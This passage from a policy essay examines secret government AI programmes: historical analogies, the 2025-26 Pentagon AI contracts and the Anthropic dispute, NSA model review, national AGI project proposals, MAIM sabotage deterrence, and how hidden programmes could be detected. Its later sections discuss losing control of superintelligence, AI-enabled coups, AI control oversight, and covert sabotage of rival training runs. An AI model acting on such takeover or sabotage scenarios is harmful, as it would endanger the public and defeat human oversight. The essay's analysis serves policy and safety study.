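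Biopreparat's real purpose stayed largely hidden for about 15 years. Western governments suspected violations but badly underestimated them until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. His information led British and American leaders to press Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 British and American experts visited four sites. Alibek, who helped prepare for the visits, described how staff removed evidence beforehand.

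Alibek had long believed that the Americans were also cheating. In December 1991 he toured former weapons sites in the United States and saw that they were not, and he emigrated the following year. Secrecy had helped sustain the Soviet programme, because even a senior official could believe it was a response to an American programme, when the Americans had ended theirs more than 20 years earlier.

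The convention did not prevent any of this, but it gave other governments a legal basis for demanding answers once they had evidence. That evidence came mainly from insiders, and only when they were able to leave.

### Asilomar

Scientists doing public research on similar techniques, by contrast, agreed to limit their work. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that inserted DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, academic researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the risk. The most dangerous experiments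 remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded.

The pause was short and clearly defined, and few laboratories could do the experiments. Most depended on public money, so funders could enforce the rules that followed. Scientists competed for credit, but hardly any had a product to sell. They could also reduce the danger by using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Writing in *Nature* in 2008, Berg doubted that the approach would work as well now that private companies employed so many scientists.

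Asilomar's organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet biologists attended the conference, but according to Alibek, Biopreparat went on to develop antibiotic-resistant microbes. A voluntary pause among scientists who publish their work could not bind a programme that kept its purpose secret.

AI lacks most of the conditions that made Asilomar work. Leading developers are companies with billions of dollars at stake, and no public funder can cut them off. A few experts can describe the most dangerous genetic experiments in a paragraph, but developers often discover what a frontier model can do only after training it. AI researchers also have no easy precaution, comparable to using weakened bacteria, that would contain a dangerous model while leaving it useful. They do know who most of the leading developers are, which makes it easier to bring them together, but this knowledge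 does not extend to secret state projects.

### How far the comparisons go

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that AI is built mostly by private companies. The Manhattan Project had a single employer that could give orders, withhold information and spend almost without limit. Today's AI developers have investors and customers, and their staff can leave to join a competitor or start one. Some people propose a "Manhattan Project" for AI, but it would have to absorb or outbid an existing industry, whereas Groves built a new one.

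AI is also useful for almost everything. An atomic bomb has essentially one purpose, so a country that agreed not to build one didn't have to give up medicines or software. Biology is a better comparison because AI models, like fermenters, can be used for peaceful or hostile purposes.

The biggest difference between AI and earlier secret weapons may be how easily AI can be copied. Soviet spies had detailed designs for the plutonium bomb by October 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949, because it still had to produce the plutonium. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the British and American bomb programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough. If AI secrets leak at a similar rate, he argues, a leading team would have almost no time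 for safety work at the end, so it has to do that work throughout development.

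## What is known of military and classified AI work today

Most public knowledge of military work with frontier models concerns the United States, where journalists can sue for government records and companies can sue the government. Contracts, court findings and published orders are the best evidence of what the parties agreed to or commanded. Officials' remarks are weaker evidence, because officials have policies to defend and secrets to keep. Outsiders can only infer how well the classified systems work and whether the government has better ones.

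### The 2025 contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. In its announcement, the office described a "commercial-first approach" but gave few details of the work (CDAO, 2025).

The Intercept, a news site, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on four agreements between AI companies and the Pentagon. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", according to Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. All four agreements also provide for the companies and the Pentagon to share information with each other.

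The companies were also to hold exercises in which they forecast the dangers of their own next models, so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise", according to contract wording reprinted in the AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on their own products. Her objection is a good reason for the Pentagon to get a second opinion, but nobody outside a company knows as much about its unreleased models. If the forecasts are good, they shorten the deployment lag only for the US government.

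The most disputed document is an amendment to OpenAI's contract, in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI told The Intercept that this was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). However, The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then hours later told The Intercept to disregard that answer. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI agreed to the clause, but by its own account the Pentagon proposed it.

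OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes part of the contract, which permits use "for all lawful purposes". The contract bars the AI from directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, a limit that would loosen if the Pentagon relaxed its policy. OpenAI says it supplies no models with their "guardrails off" and can check for itself that the Pentagon respects its limits. Outsiders must rely on the company's account of how well these safeguards work on a classified network.

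### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first of the four to put its models on the military's classified systems, and in February 2026 Claude was still the only model there, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). By then Anthropic and the Pentagon were close to ending their relationship. The fullest account of what happened is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

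US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon adopted Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025, and gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The terms of use allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

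In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation.

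The Pentagon argues that a military cannot depend on a supplier that may object to a lawful operation. Officials told Axios that arguing with a company over individual uses, before or after the fact, was unworkable. The use of Claude in the raid against Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader, had increased this worry. Pentagon officials claim that an Anthropic executive raised concerns afterwards, which the company denies. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but argues that it may not keep control over lawful military uses of a product on which operations depend.

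Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In court, Anthropic argued that the government had gone far beyond choosing a different product and was punishing the company for its views.

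Hegseth had used two laws, so two courts heard the case and reached opposite results:

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier's good faith matter? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, by two judges to one |

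Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The government's lawyers had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access a deployed system through a back door. They also conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin also pointed out that a company cannot easily be both a saboteur and so essential that the government must force it to keep supplying.

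ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law. Under the second law, a supply chain risk includes the risk that somebody will "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The dissenting judge replied that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading could apply well beyond Anthropic, although the judges also relied on the unresolved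 contract dispute. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Hegseth's remark about the other suppliers is the most revealing one for anyone studying races. A developer that alone insists on a limit loses the contract to one that does not, which is how competition lowers safety effort in models of such races. If every supplier had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or do without. Whether that would have been better depends on who ought to set the limits. A critic of the Pentagon would say the companies failed to coordinate on a sensible precaution, while its defenders would say that a handful of companies dictating terms to an elected government would be a cartel,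 and that competition worked as it should.

### Company models on secret networks

In March 2026, while the dispute was at its height, a defence official told MIT Technology Review that the Pentagon planned to let companies train models on classified data. Until then, models on secret networks could read classified documents to answer questions, but were not trained on them. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* explains that a copy of a company's model would go into an accredited data centre and train there on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Trials would start with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

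The only public evidence for this plan is one unnamed official's description, which doesn't establish that any such training has taken place. If such training happens, it will make outside checking harder. A model can sometimes reproduce what it learned in training, so the Pentagon would presumably have to keep the weights secret. Outsiders could then learn little about the retrained copy from public tests of the original model.

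On 1 May the Pentagon announced that eight companies would deploy their technology on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, some of which mainly sell chips or cloud computing. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026), the agreements cover Impact Level 6 networks, which handle secret data, and Impact Level 7 networks, which handle top secret and other highly sensitive material. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the companies had contracts while others were still settling the details.

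Replacing Claude took longer than signing the agreements. The Pentagon had ordered its removal within 180 days, a deadline that passed around the start of September. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He told reporters that military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so his praise for Claude's replacements is weak evidence of their quality. He argued more convincingly that depending on any single supplier would have been a mistake, because the lead in AI changes so often.

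The Pentagon's break with Anthropic was never complete. In April the National Security Agency (NSA), a Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Its British counterparts say they have access to Mythos through the UK's AI Security Institute. The NSA and US Cyber Command, which conducts military hacking, also set up a task force on running companies' AI models on the most secret networks. The hacking ability of models like Mythos prompted the move, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks*.

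### The NSA's classified benchmark

On 2 June 2026 President Trump gave the NSA a formal part in assessing new models, through an executive order published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order sets up a process with two stages:

- The government develops a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides which models are dangerous enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
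- The developer of such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

The order explicitly creates no licence or permit, and the developer still decides when to release the model. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, by WilmerHale, a law firm that represents Anthropic, notes that the government gets no veto. But only the second stage is voluntary. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complains that the NSA can label a company's model using a test the company can neither see nor contest (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026).

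Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because a published test would show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledges this but objects that the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress. Outsiders can't tell where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it evenly. At about the same time, the public may have lost its main official source of test results. In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House about reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The letter is good evidence that the reports were circulating, but not that they were true.

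The review also has gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers might decline to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. In August the White House told developers that the programme would not include open-weight models, whose release nobody can reverse, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). But the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that month, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

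The NSA both defends networks and breaks into them, so it can warn software makers about the flaws a new model finds or keep some of those flaws for its own operations. The order mentions only defence, but a rival government has no way to check whether the NSA is keeping any flaws, which makes this another example of Jervis's security dilemma.

Three days after the order, the president signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a broader directive on AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. It instructs agencies to obtain the most advanced models from several suppliers and to ensure that no company can switch off or alter a system they depend on. It also calls for high-security computing centres. Agencies should normally adapt commercial or open-source AI, but may develop their own where a commercial product would not meet their security or mission needs.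 A classified annex was due within 90 days.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is a committee, though its name suggests a secret laboratory. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it together with Michael and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. They have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role in it, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult companies, consumers and religious organisations.

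Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* states that the force will not operate as a research laboratory. Its name is not evidence of a project to build superintelligence either, because five days earlier the president had told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents. But Clayton's appointment puts an intelligence chief at the centre of AI policy, and he has expressed the belief that drives a race, telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

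### What can be seen of China

Outsiders know less about China's military AI, and much of what they know comes from procurement notices. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University, examined nearly 350 contracts for AI-related equipment that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. The purchases included autonomous vehicles, tools for analysing intelligence and software that predicts when equipment will need repair. Many of the suppliers were private companies.

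Three other Georgetown researchers, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, examined 2,857 PLA contract award notices from 2023 and 2024 for *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). State-owned defence companies and institutes with long military ties were the leading suppliers, but the PLA also draws on civilian AI, as the Pentagon does, through contracts with younger private companies and civilian universities.

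These notices show only what the PLA is willing to buy in public, and a contract for a system doesn't prove that the system works. Papers by military researchers also give only a partial view. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA's Academy of Military Science had adapted an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, for military intelligence. The researchers may have had no better model at the time, or they may not have been allowed to write about one. All this evidence predates the frontier models of 2026.

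American officials may know much more than is public. The June memorandum orders the intelligence agencies to give priority to studying foreign AI, but the results will mostly stay secret. It also asserts, without offering evidence, that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Readers cannot tell whether this claim rests on good intelligence or on guesswork like that behind the supposed missile gap.

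### Is a government laboratory secretly ahead?

No public evidence supports some people's suspicion that a government already has AI well beyond anything companies have built. The American evidence suggests that the US government does not.

The June memorandum orders agencies to close the "capability gap between what is available to the public" and what their own staff can use. It also calls for a plan to give agencies enough computing power and for special pay to attract AI experts. Hegseth considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude. The NSA used Anthropic's Mythos while the rest of the Pentagon was removing the company's products. An official told Vincent they could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, has its own cluster of AI chips, but built it to test models, according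 to Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says*.

None of this is conclusive. If a secret laboratory existed, very few officials would know of it, and the officials who buy commercial models might not be among them. Even Truman learned little about the atomic bomb until he became president. Even if the NSA had a better model of its own, it would still want to study the companies' models, because foreign hackers may use them.

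The physical requirements are a stronger objection. Training a frontier model takes a vast number of specialised chips, which come from very few factories, and as much electricity as a city uses. It also takes experienced researchers from a small field, where colleagues would notice if hundreds of them disappeared. Money is less of an obstacle. The four 2025 contracts were worth at most $800 million together, about 1.5 per cent of the $53 billion that Alibaba alone plans to invest. But a government could spend far more in secret, as the United States did on the Manhattan Project, which cost more than $30 billion in today's money.

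Governments have been secretly ahead before. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic. Academics found it independently a few years later, and the British government did not reveal GCHQ's discovery until 1997. That discovery required only a few talented people working with pencil and paper. A secret laboratory might likewise find a better way to train AI, but it would still need a great deal of compute to gain much from the idea.

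A government could have a company do the work in secret instead of building its own laboratory. METR's review of internal models in early 2026 makes this less likely for the four American companies it covered, but a company doing secret work might have been legally unable to show METR its best model. Too little is publicly known about China to support a similar argument, although American export controls on advanced chips would make a large hidden project harder there.

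A secret programme's lead in one narrow skill is much more plausible than a lead in AI generally. The NSA has spent decades collecting software flaws and methods of attack. If it trained a company's model on that material, it could get a model better at hacking than anything the company sells, for a small fraction of the cost of developing a new frontier model. There is no public evidence that it has done this, but a rival government could not safely assume that it hasn't.

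## Whether one secret government project would lower the risk

The US government does not seem to have a secret laboratory that is ahead of the companies, but some people think it should build one. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay arguing that superintelligence might arrive by 2030 and that the United States had to reach it before China. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in its *Recommendations*, urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the top recommendation of 32, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examined what such a project would need, drawing on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists.

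### Why one project might be safer

A national project could end the race between American companies. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by enmity. Suppose two American companies are 0.1 apart in capability with an enmity of 0.5, and a Chinese developer is 0.3 behind the leader with an enmity of 1. The second American company is the more pressing threat and limits the leader's safety to 0.2. If the two companies merge, the leader can raise its safety to 0.3. The improvement is modest because the more hostile race with the Chinese developer continues, though pooling chips and staff might also widen the American lead.

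A merger would also weaken the unilateralist's curse at home, because fewer developers could independently misjudge a dangerous model. But these gains disappear if the rival can steal the work. If theft cut the Chinese developer's gap to 0.1, the merged project's safety would fall to 0.1, lower than before the merger. Harris and Harris believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. Their evidence is mostly anonymous. Insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights, and one described a running joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". A former OpenAI researcher guessed that executives expected little punishment for bad security but feared falling behind if they improved it. A government could pay for protection that no company would buy unless its competitors did too.

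A single government project could not quickly secure its data centres and supply chain. A special forces operator told Harris and Harris that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a roughly $2 billion data centre. The site's head of security estimated that getting it running again would take at least six months. That weakness is cheap to fix, but others are not. Most American transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts, and one Taiwanese company makes 70 per cent of the world's chips for monitoring servers. Harris and Harris expect that moving such production to the United States or its allies would take years.

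A project with a secure lead could use part of it for extra safety work and still finish first, which is why Aschenbrenner wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The lead is small at present, with the best open-weight models only about half a year behind the best closed ones at hacking. The government would also have to be willing to slow down near the end, and a programme "dedicated to racing", in the commission's words, might not be.

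Newer arguments for state control have different aims. According to SoylentNews, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but thought this unlikely. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues from the left for expropriating the AI companies, which he considers dangerous and increasingly embedded in the security state. Public ownership could end domestic competition without any secrecy. Adam Thierer opposes government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He observes that every major technological revolution has prompted calls for central management in the name of safety, security or jobs. This history is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about AI.

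### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing to an official American project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on 24 November 2025. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), describes an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Energy Department runs the mission, and its main task is to build a computing platform where scientists can train models on the government's scientific data and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate experiments. The order names fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, but does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

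The Genesis Mission's work is spread across many projects and organisations. It had 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). About 70 organisations have joined its consortium, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion, partly in computing time and access to models. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office.

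The Genesis Mission resembles the Manhattan Project mainly in its rhetoric. Its stated purpose is to speed up science, and it does not merge the AI companies or stop them competing. Some of the work may be classified, because the order establishing it includes national security sites and requires the platform to follow classification rules.

### The Manhattan Trap

Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that states know this. Katzke and Futerman argue from the same assumptions that states should not race, because racing would risk an attack by rivals, a loss of control and a concentration of power at home.

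Being first would bring the military advantage only if AI improved too suddenly for rivals to keep up and could defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even superintelligence could overcome nuclear states' countermeasures. If he is right, rivals have less reason to attack, but being first is also worth much less.

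If the advantage is real, a rival has a motive to attack before the project succeeds. But the suddenness that makes superintelligence decisive would also give the rival little warning. It might have to attack on the basis of a forecast, while the project still looked like ordinary AI development. The *Triple Risk* paper doubts that China or the United States would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless activity. But it adds that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a visible explosion in AI capability might provoke a similar response. An attack is therefore less certain than Katzke and Futerman's premises suggest, though even a small chance of nuclear war is a serious danger.

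Katzke and Futerman see three ways for a project to avoid attack without an agreement. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, might not know how close the project is, or might believe they can still win. A rival that believes it can win must be close behind, which leaves the leader no time for safety. If the lead is long enough to allow safety work, it is also long enough to frighten the rival. Good security gives a rival more reason to destroy the work, because the rival can no longer copy it. These points most weaken Aschenbrenner's argument, which requires a long, secure lead that China will tolerate.

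Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely developers are to lose control of AI, but argue that the risk is higher if their opponents' assumptions are correct. If AI improves very suddenly, developers have little time to find out whether their methods of control still work. A supporter of a government project can answer that the government would pay for safety research that the market does not reward, as Harris and Harris recommend. Yet the researchers they interviewed typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at between 10 and 80 per cent. These are guesses from a dozen people, but even 10 per cent would be an extraordinary risk for a government to accept.

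An AI system that could defeat foreign armies could also defeat opponents at home, and Katzke and Futerman worry that whoever controlled it could stage a coup. They argue that the system would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Working out those principles would take time and public debate, which a secret race does not allow. Harris and Harris recognise the danger and propose controls "analogous to the nuclear chain of command", so that nobody can use the technology unchecked. The comparison is weak because the American president alone can order a nuclear launch, as War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* points out.

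The same article notes that the heads of AI companies already make major decisions on their own, so private development also concentrates power. But companies have competitors and a government can regulate them, while a single state project with a decisive lead would have no domestic rival of comparable power.

Supporters could reject the argument at several points:

| Claim they could deny | Effect on the risk of attack | Effect on the case for racing |
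|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence would be militarily decisive | Falls | Much weaker |
| China understands this | Falls, until China does | Weaker, unless China will soon catch on |
| China would dare to attack | Falls | Unchanged |

Supporters of a secret government project can best defend it by arguing that China would not dare to attack, because this argument leaves the reason for racing intact. However, it does not address loss of control or the concentration of power.

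They could also argue that the United States should act before China takes superintelligence seriously. The *Triple Risk* paper finds little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and it blames American interests, including the technology industry, for much of the talk of such a race. But it warns that this talk could provoke China into a real race, and China would find a declared national project hard to ignore. The paper also warns that the United States might lose, but this is less likely to persuade supporters, who would see it as a reason to go faster.

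### Could the project stay secret?

Using a head start in this way would require secrecy. Katzke and Futerman think that secrecy is unlikely to last, because rivals could monitor the project's energy use, buildings, suppliers and researchers. Harris and Harris want the project to have a new gigawatt-scale site, which would be hard to hide from satellites. Hiding the work inside a company's existing data centres would be easier, because the buildings and power use would have an innocent explanation, but Harris and Harris consider those sites insecure.

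A government could hide how capable its models were more easily than it could hide the programme itself. Rivals would probably know that the programme existed, even though its work was classified. China would know that the United States was trying to build superintelligence but would have to guess how close it was, as Americans once had to guess the number of Soviet missiles.

### Deterrence by sabotage

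In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that rivals would not allow such a project to finish. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, they sabotage its project, because they are in danger whether it controls its superintelligence or loses control of it. No state would try this if every state expected such sabotage.

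The responses they describe become more severe by stages:

- Spies collect information on the project, its staff and its buildings.
- Hackers or insiders secretly spoil the training of a model, or make its chips fail more often.
- Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
- Armed forces strike those sites.
- The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

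Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, and that this form of deterrence already exists by default. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear in advance that they are willing to sabotage, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972 when they limited missile defences. Harris and Harris also favour remote sites, but because they would make the project harder to spy on.

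They hope the stalemate will give states a reason to accept inspections. AI systems might do the inspections by examining code on site and reporting only whether the project had kept to the rules, so the inspecting state would learn no secrets.

Deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on seeing what a rival is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues say that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. A national project would probably isolate its networks and vet its staff, so MAIM would work less well against it than against careless companies.

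States would also have to know when to act. AI research becomes automated gradually, so there would be no unmistakable event like a nuclear attack to respond to. Hendrycks and colleagues treat fully autonomous AI research as the great danger, but AI agents already do much of the engineering at leading developers, and nobody has agreed how much more automation would justify an attack. Their paper lists defining thresholds and watching rival projects among its "wicked problems", meaning open-ended problems without a purely technical solution.

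Even a successful attack might only delay the project. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, but Iran went on enriching uranium. A state that lost a data centre could resume work elsewhere if it had copies of its model weights and enough spare chips. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that hardening a project would be prohibitively slow and expensive. An underground site could take three to five times as long to build and push costs into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Cheap attacks like the one the special forces operator described support this argument, at least until builders fix the weaknesses.

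The most serious criticism of MAIM is that sabotage could start a war. Training runs often fail for innocent reasons, so a state might blame its rival for an accident or mistake a limited attack for the beginning of a larger one. Agreed rules would reduce these mistakes, but a state would still have to attack first, on uncertain evidence about what a rival's AI might become, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack. In the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It did not do so, even though China did not yet have a nuclear arsenal. MAIM therefore gives more reason to expect spying and cyberattacks against a national project than to expect them to stop it reliably.

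### Safety research and dissent inside the project

Secrecy would also affect how safely the project was run. A government could give safety researchers compute and early access to dangerous models, which they might not get from a company. Harris and Harris want several leaders, with separate responsibilities for strategy, security and control, to approve any training run likely to produce dangerous capabilities. They also want a specialist in AI control who reports directly to the project's leaders.

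However, all these people would work for the project. Outside researchers could not repeat its experiments or test its models, much as nobody outside the bomb programme could check whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Strict vetting would also leave the project with fewer people. Many leading AI researchers in the United States are Chinese nationals, whom Harris and Harris regard as a security risk, but excluding them would deprive the project of people who could build its models or find their faults.

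The findings might not reach other countries either. The *Triple Risk* paper argues that every state gains when its rivals keep control of their AI, so a state should share its safety discoveries with them. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A secret project could also share its safety methods, but officials would first have to decide that publishing them would not reveal too much about the model.

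Insiders told Harris and Harris that executives at some leading AI companies had shut down calls for better security, and that companies were trying to crack down on researchers they suspected of talking to the government. A national project would at least let the government hear from such researchers directly. Harris and Harris propose strong protection for researchers whose assessments contradict those of their managers, but the warnings would go to the project's leaders, who would be under the same pressure to win. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies publicly called for a slower pace. Staff in a single secret project could go to prison for telling the public why they were worried, and would have no competing American laboratory to join if their leaders ignored them.

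## How a hidden AI programme could be detected

A government can forbid the staff of a secret AI project to talk, but the project still needs chips, electricity and buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, defines large-scale AI work as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Researchers usually measure such quantities in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts day and night and must shed the same amount of heat.

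A hidden programme's staffing and spending can also reveal it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could help advance frontier AI. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a national project would cost about $122 billion a year if it took the same share of the American economy as the Manhattan Project did at its peak. Spending on that scale would be hard to hide in a budget.

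A covert programme could run in a known data centre or a hidden one. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate problems because a method that solves one may be useless for the other.

### Chip supply records

Few companies can make the parts of an AI chip. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could therefore follow every new chip from the factory to a known data centre.

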